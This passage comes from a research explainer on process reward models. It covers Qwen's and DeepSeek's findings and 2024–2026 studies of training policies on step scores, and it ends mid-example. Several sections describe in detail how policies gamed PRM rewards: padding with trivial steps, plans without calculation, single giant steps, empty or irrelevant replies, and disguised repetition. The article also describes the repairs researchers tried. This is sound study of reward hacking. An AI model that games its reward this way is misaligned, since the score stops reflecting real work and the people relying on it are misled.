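The larger PRM's F1 for judging steps is twice the ORM's, but the PRM is only 0.4 points better at choosing solutions. A bigger gain was possible. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of the problems, so a perfect scorer would reach 74.7.

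Other tests gave similar results. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the ORM scored 70.8 and the larger PRM 70.7, while the smaller PRM fell below majority voting. With 64 solutions per problem on a different group of test sets, the ORM scored 60.5 and the PRM 59.2. That lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, a set of only 30 problems, where the ORM got 11 right and the PRM 7. The PRM averaged slightly higher on the other five sets.

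Qwen also used the larger PRM to guide a search by picking the best of eight candidates at every step. The search solved 66.6% of the problems, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions from the same model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a value model may be better suited to search, because a correct step can still fail to lead to a solution. Monte Carlo labels could therefore remain useful for guiding a search even though they are poor evidence of correctness.

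Both PRMs outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that had judged their training data, on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2, while even the 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5. Part of the gap may come from the PRMs' familiarity with similar solutions, since they were trained on solutions from Qwen's mathematics models, and the Qwen2.5-Math models generated 768 of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. But the gap is large, which suggests that filtering removed many of the judge's mistakes.

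### No verdict on reinforcement learning

Qwen's paper criticises one way of labelling steps and one way of testing PRMs, then offers better versions of both. It does not reject PRMs as a whole, although it is easy to read it that way alongside DeepSeek's report on R1, which appeared in the same month. The version Zhang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025 makes the same case.

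Zhang and colleagues used their PRMs to choose solutions or guide a search, but did not train a policy on the scores, so the paper does not report reward hacking in training. They list as a limitation that the best ways to use PRMs in reinforcement learning "remain unexplored". Their findings are still a reason to worry about such training, because a PRM that overrates flawed solutions with right answers would be an unreliable reward.

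The ProcessBench paper doesn't train a policy on step scores either, and no other Qwen paper on reward models seems to describe a policy exploiting a PRM. This is only weak evidence that Qwen never had the problem, because the technical report for one of its language models could easily mention it.

### ProcessBench scores in 2026

Qwen's PRMs still compare well with other PRMs. In September, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tried a new training method and found Qwen's model the strongest overall on ProcessBench, although the new method did better on the MATH problems. In November, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM that reads the rest of a solution before judging each step. Its table omits the PRMs that Qwen released in January 2025, the larger of which had scored 78.3.

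Models that write out a check before giving a verdict have scored higher. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists scores for one such model, FlexiVe, that average 86.3 across the four sets. This is close to the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024 with only a prompt, which is still the highest score in the GPRM comparison. These tables don't include the frontier models of 2026, so they give little idea of how well the strongest current models can find errors.

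General models have probably overtaken the specialised PRMs. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that Qwen3 models without special training already check steps better than Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. They argue that trained verifiers become outdated quickly because models tend to get better at checking solutions as they get better at solving problems. But the two abilities don't always improve together. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to solve problems did better on competition questions than one trained to give step feedback, but scored 14.9 points lower on ProcessBench.

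The benchmark is also becoming dated. Its solutions average between five and nine steps, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used tests with much longer reasoning instead. One of these, Hard2Verify, uses problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on it, while the best PRMs scored between 35 and 60. Hard2Verify measures accuracy on individual steps, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on ProcessBench, but they show a large gap between PRMs and a strong general model.

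## January 2025: DeepSeek lists process reward models among its failures

In the same month as Qwen's report, DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. Anyone could download R1, and with one attempt per problem it solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME, about the same as the 79.2% of OpenAI's latest o1. DeepSeek also described its training methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which OpenAI had not done for o1. DeepSeek had not used a PRM for either model, and it gave its reasons under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts".

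### Rewards without a learned scorer

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and gave it no example solutions to imitate, suspecting that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. The reward was the sum of two parts:

- The accuracy reward was a verifiable reward for a right answer in mathematics or for code that passed its tests.
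- The format reward was for putting the chain of thought between a pair of tags, which kept it separate from the answer.

Neither part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million solutions. Each solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000.

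R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (77.9% in the later journal version). It solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems with one attempt each, compared with 78.2% for a much older OpenAI model that used a PRM to choose the best of N attempts.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then ran reinforcement learning with the same kind of rule-based rewards. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. This reward applied to the reasoning text itself, but a program could compute it by counting words. It made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

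DeepSeek did use learned reward models in R1's final stage of training, for general requests that no rule can check. One scored the final summary for helpfulness, and another scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for safety. DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic problems.

### What DeepSeek wrote about PRMs

The passage on PRMs is a single paragraph of seven sentences. It starts by calling PRMs a reasonable way to guide a model towards better solutions, then lists three limitations:

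- It is hard to "explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning".
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels produced by models may not be good enough, and labelling by hand does not scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek concludes that PRMs are good at reranking a model's responses and can help guide a search. But in its large-scale reinforcement learning experiments, the advantages of PRMs were limited compared with the computation they added.

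DeepSeek cautioned that the failures came from the early stages of developing R1 and do not imply that such methods are "incapable of developing effective reasoning models". The passage gives no accuracy figures and does not describe the PRM, its training labels or the policy it was meant to improve, so outsiders can't tell how good the PRM was.

The PRM results could depend heavily on the size of the policy. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek reports that its first reinforcement learning runs used models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their responses got longer, these models began to repeat themselves. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 to 671 billion parameters. If DeepSeek tested PRMs on the small models, it tested them on models with which its other experiments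 were failing too. The reference to large-scale training suggests that at least some PRM experiments were bigger, but DeepSeek doesn't give their size.

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to reviewers by describing the model in less human terms and clarifying technical details, such as the kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek moved the PRM passage from the main paper to the supplement without changing its wording or adding figures. The supplement also has new material on reward hacking and the need for reliable rewards, which helps readers judge DeepSeek's reasons.

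Elsewhere, DeepSeek describes reward hacking in weaker terms than "inevitably". In January 2025 it wrote that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. The *Nature* article and the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* instead refer to DeepSeek's "observation" that such models are susceptible to it.

### Where a step begins and ends

One of R1-Zero's solutions shows why steps are hard to define. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. An intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice and correctly reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait.", said it was having an "aha moment", and started again from the original equation. If every line counts as a step, the exclamation is a step with no mathematical content, and the restart repeats an earlier step.

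The lack of a natural step in general reasoning affects any PRM that judges correctness, because a labeller needs a definite claim to judge. It matters much less for value, which is defined after any token, even mid-thought. Luo and colleagues had cut solutions into 16 pieces without looking for natural boundaries, and the implicit PRMs of Yuan and colleagues can score any stretch of text. DeepSeek also worked around the problem in its tree search experiments by prompting the model to mark its own steps with tags.

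### The cost and quality of labels

DeepSeek's complaint about automatic labels matches what Qwen's researchers had just found about Monte Carlo labelling. DeepSeek knew that method well. It counts the Math-Shepherd paper, which introduced the method, among its own previous work, and that paper's first author, Peiyi Wang, also co-wrote the R1 paper.

But this objection depends on how good labelling methods were in 2024. Qwen's PRMs improved greatly once the team kept only the solutions on which two labelling methods agreed. DeepSeek doesn't report trying anything similar.

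Long chains of thought also make labelling more expensive. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's labellers had marked about eleven steps per solution, while an R1 solution could easily have more than a hundred.

At this length, Monte Carlo labels for a modest dataset of 10,000 solutions would take more tokens than all the solutions in R1-Zero's main training run, by a rough estimate. Suppose a step is 50 tokens, so an average solution has about 176 steps, and the completer writes 8 completions from each step. If each completion is as long as the part of the solution it replaces, labelling one solution takes about 6.2 million tokens, and labelling 10,000 takes 62 billion. R1-Zero's 5.3 million training solutions would total about 47 billion tokens at the same average length.

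Binary search can find the first error among 176 steps in about 8 checks, or 64 completions, which would reduce the total for 10,000 solutions to around 3 billion tokens. The method was available from June 2024, but it assumes that a solution never recovers from its first error, and R1-Zero had learned to go back and correct itself.

### Reward hacking and retraining

Reward hacking is a risk with any learned reward, so DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models, whether outcome or process, on reasoning tasks. To support the claim that PRMs lead to hacking, it cites a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on over-optimising reward models, but that paper studied models that score whole responses.

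The example of hacking in the supplement concerns the reward model for helpfulness, so it doesn't involve a PRM either. DeepSeek had taken some care with this model's training data, which consisted of 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that did not call for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

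When DeepSeek trained a policy on this model's scores, the reward rose over about 700 updates while accuracy on Codeforces programming contest problems fell. The drop was at most eight percentage points, since all the plotted accuracies lie between 28% and 36%. DeepSeek's explanation is that a policy can learn to write responses that a biased reward model overrates. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 updates, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400.

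DeepSeek thus kept using a scorer that it knew a policy could hack, and limited the damage by using it briefly. It could have tried the same with a PRM, but mathematics and code already had a better reward, while no program can check whether an essay is helpful. The case against PRMs is therefore much stronger for problems with stored answers than for tasks without them. In the *Nature* article, DeepSeek calls reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge and hopes for a more robust reward model. Later that year, it worked on one such task with DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to grade whole proofs.

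DeepSeek trusts models to make some judgements. The supplement describes two approaches as robust against hacking, one of which has a language model compare an answer with a stored correct answer. This works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence and less well for long-form writing. Comparing two short answers leaves much less room for error than deciding whether an unfamiliar line of algebra is right.

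All learned rewards need new data as the policy changes, but that data is harder to get for a PRM. For an outcome reward model (ORM), the training run already supplies it, because a program has marked every answer right or wrong. An ordinary PRM needs new step labels each time. Implicit PRMs avoid this problem by learning from outcomes alone, but Yuan and colleagues published that method only in December 2024, probably too late for DeepSeek's early experiments.

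DeepSeek doesn't break down the extra computation. A learned scorer takes up GPU memory and must process every solution, while answer checks need no model on the GPU and can run alongside other work. But scoring a finished solution takes much less computation than generating one, so labelling and retraining probably accounted for most of the overhead.

### Tree search and the value model

The other method under "Unsuccessful Attempts" is Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising, and updates its estimates as it explores. DeepSeek's version worked in rounds:

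1. The policy wrote its solutions in tagged steps, and a value model guided the search for answers to a collection of problems.
2. DeepSeek trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and answers that the search had produced.
3. The improved models then ran the search again.

DeepSeek found the space of possible texts too large to search. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. For example, if the model generates the right next step only 5% of the time and the limit is four continuations, all four will be wrong 81% of the time, and the search can only choose among them.

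The value model was the other problem. It guided every step of the search, so its mistakes affected which solutions the policy later learned from. AlphaGo depended on a value model that kept improving, and DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text. DeepSeek concludes, much as it does about PRMs, that tree search with a value model trained in advance can improve the answers of a fixed policy, but that using it to improve the policy repeatedly remains a significant challenge.

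DeepSeek's argument for GRPO over PPO in the supplement also counts against value models here, because the final reward is harder to predict when the policy may later revise what it has written. Value is still meaningful, since the probability of success includes the chance that the policy will notice a mistake and fix it, but good and bad steps become harder to tell apart. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time after Bea's correct second line and 90% of the time after her wrong third line, because it usually catches the error. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 220 completions from each line, compared with the 8 that Math-Shepherd used. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels have the same weakness.

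DeepSeek also published an experiment that bears on this. In PPO, a setting called λ controls how much each update relies on the value model's predictions. Without discounting, the advantage of token t is

$$A_t = \sum_{k \geq t} \lambda^{k-t}\,(r_k + V_{k+1} - V_k),$$

where V_k is the predicted final reward just before token k, and r_k is the reward for token k, which is zero until the end of the solution. At λ = 1, the predictions in the middle cancel out, and the advantage is the actual final reward minus V_t. At λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks quickly with distance. For a token 100 places before the end it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so nearly all the credit for earlier tokens comes from the value model's predictions.

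On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the usual default, and nearly as well at λ = 1. PPO did better when it relied less on its value model's predictions about partial solutions. This is only one model on one dataset, and a value model is not a PRM, but the result is more specific evidence than anything in the passage on PRMs.

### DeepSeek's earlier success and Kimi k1.5

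In *DeepSeekMath*, published less than a year before R1, DeepSeek reported good results from step rewards. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* cited that work and Math-Shepherd as evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning. Its only criticism in that passage was that both depended heavily on supervised data, which takes a long time to gather.

The two accounts are compatible. Setlur and colleagues had judged the gain over outcome rewards in this kind of work to be very small, and such a gain could easily fail to justify training and running a PRM. The earlier work also used a much smaller policy, and R1-Zero could eventually write solutions 64 times as long, so a PRM that was useful for short solutions in 2024 could have been of little use for R1. Without figures from DeepSeek, it is impossible to say whether the PRM's scores got worse or outcome rewards got good enough.

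Another Chinese company, Moonshot, independently reached a similar position. It released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day as R1, as the blogger morluto notes. Moonshot described its reinforcement learning method as simple and effective, and emphasised that it did not rely on Monte Carlo tree search, value functions or PRMs. It credited longer contexts and better policy optimisation instead.

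Kimi k1.5 and R1 together are strong evidence that a developer could build a competitive reasoning model without a PRM, but weaker evidence that a PRM would not have helped. Moonshot said it left out a PRM for simplicity, so its statement isn't a second report of a failed experiment.

*LongR* (2026) describes R1 as a return to rule-based, outcome-only rewards that let a model improve "without hacking risks". This fairly describes the aim for mathematics and code, but R1's last 400 updates included learned rewards, and a rule-based reward can still be exploited if its tests are incomplete. *LongR* also proposes denser rewards for reasoning over long documents, where it cites evidence that outcome rewards alone bring limited gains.

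## 2024–2026: how models exploit step rewards, and the repairs tried

DeepSeek wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, but published no experiment to show it. Other groups ran such experiments between 2024 and 2026, and their policies usually learned to exploit the PRM, in one case within 25 updates. Several repairs worked, although they were tested on much smaller models than R1.

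### Why extra steps pay

A PRM that ranks solutions well can still fail in training, because the policy learns to write whatever the PRM overrates. The usual way of combining step scores in training makes this worse. To rank finished solutions, researchers mostly take the product or the minimum of the step scores, but standard reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy then adds seven trivial steps, such as restatements of the question, that score 0.9 each:

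| Method | Three steps | With seven trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.039 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sum more than quadruples although the mistake is still there. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because high scores on trivial steps also raise the average.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a policy learned to increase its reward by adding trivial steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, using a verifiable reward plus the scores of a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. A correct answer earned 5 and each step earned up to 1, so six trivial steps at 0.9 earned more than solving the problem. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, contains steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve"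 (0.93). Later steps are single words or an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total reward was 146.42.

The effect on accuracy was severe:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Verifiable reward | 30.6% |
| Verifiable reward and ORM | 30.6% |
| Verifiable reward and PRM | 11.2% |
| Verifiable reward and PRM, clipped | 30.3% |
| Verifiable reward and PRM, differences | 30.7% |
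| Verifiable reward and PRM, both remedies | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training problems, and accuracy fell further after that. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. The ORM neither helped nor hurt, probably because a program was already checking whether the answers were correct, which is what the ORM is trained to predict.

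### Two ways to cap the total

Gao and colleagues' first remedy, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Each step's reward is zero or negative. With η = 0.5, the steps of the solution in the example get 0, 0 and −0.4, and the seven extra steps add nothing.

The second remedy replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a solution with K steps,

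$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

PPO credits a step with its return, which is the total reward from that step to the end. When the differences are added up, everything cancels except r_k, so each step's return is its own score, however many steps follow. A worse next step therefore raises a step's reward but not its return. The example solution's total is 0.9 with or without the padding.

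The two remedies removed the harm and left a small benefit. Gao and colleagues got their best result by combining them, which scored 0.9 points above the verifiable reward alone, or about 43 of the 5,000 test problems. On the strongest model they tried, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the whole training run raised accuracy on MATH from 83.30% to 83.38%.

### Crediting a solution with its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing is the main cause of the hacking and that training should use the minimum, as ranking often does. In their method, PURE, the return of step t in an n-step solution is

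$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \leq w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where w is the step with the lowest score. Earlier steps share the blame because they led to the worst one, while later steps make no difference to the minimum.

PURE achieves this without changes to the rest of the training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and the code then adds up the results as usual:

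$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

The sum approaches the true minimum as the temperature T decreases. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, which gives the example solution a total of 0.1005. Adding the seven extra steps raises the total only to 0.1024.

One of their training examples is a nine-step wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. Their PRM gave the first mistake, in step 5, a score of −0.53, but it scored the four steps before it between 0.75 and 0.99. Summing the scores gives step 1 a return of 2.54 and step 2 a return of 1.57, so the update strongly reinforces the opening of a wrong solution. The first three steps only plan the work, so reinforcing them teaches the policy to plan and never calculate. In the PURE version, with T = 1, every step gets a negative return and step 5 gets the lowest, −0.32.

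This makes PURE look better at locating mistakes than it was in training. At T = 0.1, the same scores give each of the first five steps a return of about −0.66, so the good steps are penalized as much as the first wrong one. PURE prevents padding partly by giving up the detailed credit assignment that made PRMs attractive.

Relying on the lowest step score can also put the blame on the wrong step. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* that the lowest score may belong to a detour that has little bearing on the rest of the solution. They instead use a weighted combination of all the scores, which they tested on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

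### What PURE gained

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K. It was good at evaluating steps by the standards of the time, averaging 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best PRM in the original ProcessBench paper. But when they trained policies on its summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even with some verifiable rewards mixed in. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

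With the minimum-based return, they compared three kinds of reward on about 8,000 MATH problems. One used only the PRM, one used only verifiable rewards, and one used the PRM on every problem plus verifiable rewards on a random tenth of them. The figures are averages over five sets of competition-level problems:

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable only | PRM and a tenth verifiable |
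|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The runs with a PRM also matched the accuracy of the run with verifiable rewards alone on the 500 MATH problems in about 30% as many steps.

The PRM-only results are impressive for a method that never checks an answer during training. However, PRM800K covers 12,000 MATH problems, so the PRM had very likely been trained on labelled solutions to many of the problems used to train the policy. The PRM800K labellers had also seen the correct answers.

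The combined method's average of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 problems. It solved 33 of them, while the PRM alone and verifiable rewards alone each solved 24. On the other four sets the averages are almost equal, at 46.0 for the combined method, 45.4 for the PRM and 45.3 for verifiable rewards. The combined method also came first with both other policies, so it probably helps, but by less than five points. All of these scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline.

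### The hacks that remained

With the PRM alone, the decline came at step 270. The PRM's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only run and call it inevitable when a PRM is the only reward. They describe three hacks, each with a different cause:

- **Planning without solving.** Under summed rewards, the policy learned to write plans. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it produced seven headed steps about which identities to use and never worked out a number.
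- **One enormous step.** A program split solutions into steps at blank lines. An early way of calculating the advantage penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. One such solution places a triangle wrongly on a grid and gives the length of a median as √545 instead of 30, all in a single step.
- **No solution at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing what follows, so a harmless remark gets a high score even if the solution ends there. This was the hack at step 270.

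Checking some answers prevented the last of these in the main runs, but training could still fail. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions, which the answer check rewarded because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed four steps later. They tried using a program to detect repeated text and give such solutions no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

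Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, report a PRM-only run without this kind of decline. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is where the solution first goes irreparably wrong, and the reward is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h(t)).$$

This reward is never above zero, so an extra step cannot raise the total. The rewards add up to the log of the product of the 1 − h(t) terms, and that product is the model's estimate of the probability that the solution succeeds. Summing the rewards in training therefore amounts to ranking solutions by the product. If the three steps in the first example have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards total −2.51, and the seven extra steps lower the total to −3.25.

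In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only rewards from a PRM, without checking its answers. An ordinary PRM led to repetitive text and falling accuracy, but with the researchers' own PRM, rewards and accuracy rose together. The resulting policy averaged 48.5% on six sets of problems, compared with 43.7% for a policy trained only on verifiable rewards. Nearly half of that lead comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where it solved 13 and the other policy solved 9. Even so, this is the clearest published counterexample to the claim that a PRM cannot be the only reward.

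### Updating the PRM as the policy changes

A better formula doesn't help if the PRM's judgements become outdated. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PRIME, which retrains the PRM at every training step. PRIME uses the implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues, which needs only outcome labels.

PRIME scores individual tokens. Leaving out an optional discount, the advantage of token t in solution i is

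$$A^i_t = \sum_{s \geq t} \left(r^i_s - \bar{r}^{\,-i}\right) + \left(o^i - \bar{o}^{\,-i}\right),$$

where r is a token's process reward and o is the verifiable reward for the whole solution. Each bar is an average over the other solutions to the same problem. PRIME therefore still adds up process rewards. But an implicit PRM's rewards add up to its score for the whole solution, and each update trains that score to predict whether the answer is right. If the policy finds a way to inflate the total of wrong solutions, the next updates should push it back down.

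Cui and colleagues compared the updated PRM with a fixed one. The fixed PRM started out good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the updated one improved. They also found that a copy of the initial policy was a better starting point for the PRM than a model they had trained on 500,000 extra solutions from other language models. They suspect the extra solutions were too different from the policy's own.

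A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME for 240 steps averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. The 6.9% gain reported in the paper's introduction is in training reward, not test accuracy. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so PRIME needed about half the time. In a run of 800 steps, its advantage was 3.7 points, which suggests that PRIME did more than speed up early training.

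PRIME addresses DeepSeek's complaint about the resources needed to retrain the reward model. But it needs a stored answer or tests for every problem, so it can supplement verifiable rewards but not replace them.

### Using the PRM only to find the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, point out that ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step, while most training methods use the PRM's exact scores as rewards. Their method, VPPO, uses the PRM only to locate the first error, and only in solutions with wrong answers. They used the smaller of the PRMs that Qwen released in January 2025 and counted the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error, because that threshold had worked best on ProcessBench.

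In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average that error came about a third of the way through. VPPO is meant to preserve these correct early steps. It gives a reward of 1 to every token of a correct solution, 0.5 to the tokens before the first error in a wrong solution, and 0 to the rest. It then subtracts the group's average reward.

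Suppose one of four equally long solutions is right and the other three each go wrong halfway through. Tokens get a reward of 1 in the right solution, 0.5 before an error and 0 after it, so the group average is about 0.44 and the advantages are 0.56, 0.06 and −0.44. If all four solutions go wrong halfway through, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.25 before the errors and −0.25 after them. The policy can still learn from this group, whereas GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero.

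The policy learned to exploit this too, by splitting its work into many tiny steps. VPPO recognises steps by labels such as "Step 4" and gives no credit for any part of a step that contains a mistake, so tiny steps let the policy get credit for most of the text before the mistake. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the reward from the last part of each good opening, a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but they describe it as a partial fix that still depends on the labels.

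The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of competition problems. The middle column is for a method that adds the PRM's average step score to the verifiable reward:

| Policy | GRPO | With average PRM score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Using the PRM's scores as rewards made all three policies worse than plain GRPO, but using the same PRM to locate errors made them better by 1.4 to 1.9 points. This is good evidence that how a method uses a PRM can matter as much as the PRM's quality. VPPO takes about 1.1 times as long per step as GRPO. It raised by 2.5 to 6.6 points the share of AIME problems the policies solved at least once in 128 attempts, so it doesn't seem to have narrowed the range of solutions they try.

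### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only for groups in which every solution fails. Groups with both right and wrong solutions get ordinary GRPO training. The PRM still applies to many problems, because a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and on 39.9% after a pass of GRPO training.

For those problems, VeriGate adds up the step scores from each step to the end, then normalises the sums across the group. The paper proves that the policy gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the sums in a group equally. The proof doesn't cover padding, which raises the sums in only one solution. In a group that contains the three-step solution from the first example and its padded version, the wrong step, scored 0.1, gets an advantage of −1.46 in the short solution and +0.99 in the padded one, so the update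 reinforces the mistake in the padded solution.

Limiting which problems the PRM is used on seems to provide most of the protection. When the researchers used it on every problem, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell from 41.6% to 34.0%.

The paper also shows that using the minimum or the product of the step scores does not by itself prevent exploitation. When the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on the product of the PRM's scores alone, its accuracy on MATH was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for GRPO. The policy had learned a verbose step-by-step style that the PRM scored highly. On a set of hard problems, its solutions averaged 0.51 with the Qwen PRM used in training but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's PRM. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so the policy trained on the product had mostly learned to exploit the Qwen PRM's weaknesses.

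VeriGate improved on GRPO by about 20% for the smaller policy and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, according to its abstract. These are averages of relative gains, and solving one more AIME problem counts as a 50% gain. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. For the smaller policy, a revised form of GRPO with no PRM achieved more than half of the 3.0-point gain.

### How far "inevitably" holds

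DeepSeek's claim is well supported for the most obvious way of using a PRM, which is to train it once and make the sum of its step scores a large part of the reward. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both saw accuracy collapse under those conditions, even with some verifiable rewards. But "inevitably" is too strong for PRMs in general. PRIME stayed ahead of outcome rewards for 800 steps, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues avoided hacking without checking any answers.

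It is harder to say whether the repairs would have helped DeepSeek, mainly because the experiments were so small. The policies had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion. PRIME's longest run used about 820,000 solutions, and R1-Zero's used about 5.3 million. Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only run had already failed after about 138,000 solutions, so a method that looks stable for a few hundred steps could easily fail later. The effect of model size is unclear. A larger policy might find subtler errors to exploit, but in the VeriGate experiments, training on the product of PRM scores lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's MATH score by less than a point and ruined the smaller policy.

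Testing PRMs on labelled solutions won't settle this, since the PRM that caused training to collapse at step 25 had scored well on ProcessBench. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on the policies they train. At DeepSeek's scale, that would mean paying for two long training runs, one with a PRM and one without. Developers have only a modest reason to do so, because PRMs gained one to four points over outcome rewards in small experiments.

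## 2025–2026: what a correct step is when a model backtracks

Most step labels made before 2025 are based on the assumption that a solution doesn't recover from a mistake. OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first wrong step, and ProcessBench tests nothing beyond it. This works for short solutions, where later lines usually build on the error. Reasoning models like R1 write long chains of thought, in which they try an approach, go back and sometimes fix their mistakes. A solution can then contain a false line and still reach the right answer by valid reasoning. DeepSeek had complained that steps are hard to define and judge, and backtracking makes both harder.

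### Four ways to label one solution

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 as follows:

1. 17 × 20 = 340.
2. 17 × 4 = 58.
3. The total is 398.
4. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68.
5. The total is 408.

The answer is right, and the slip is in step 2. The labels for the later steps depend on the rule:

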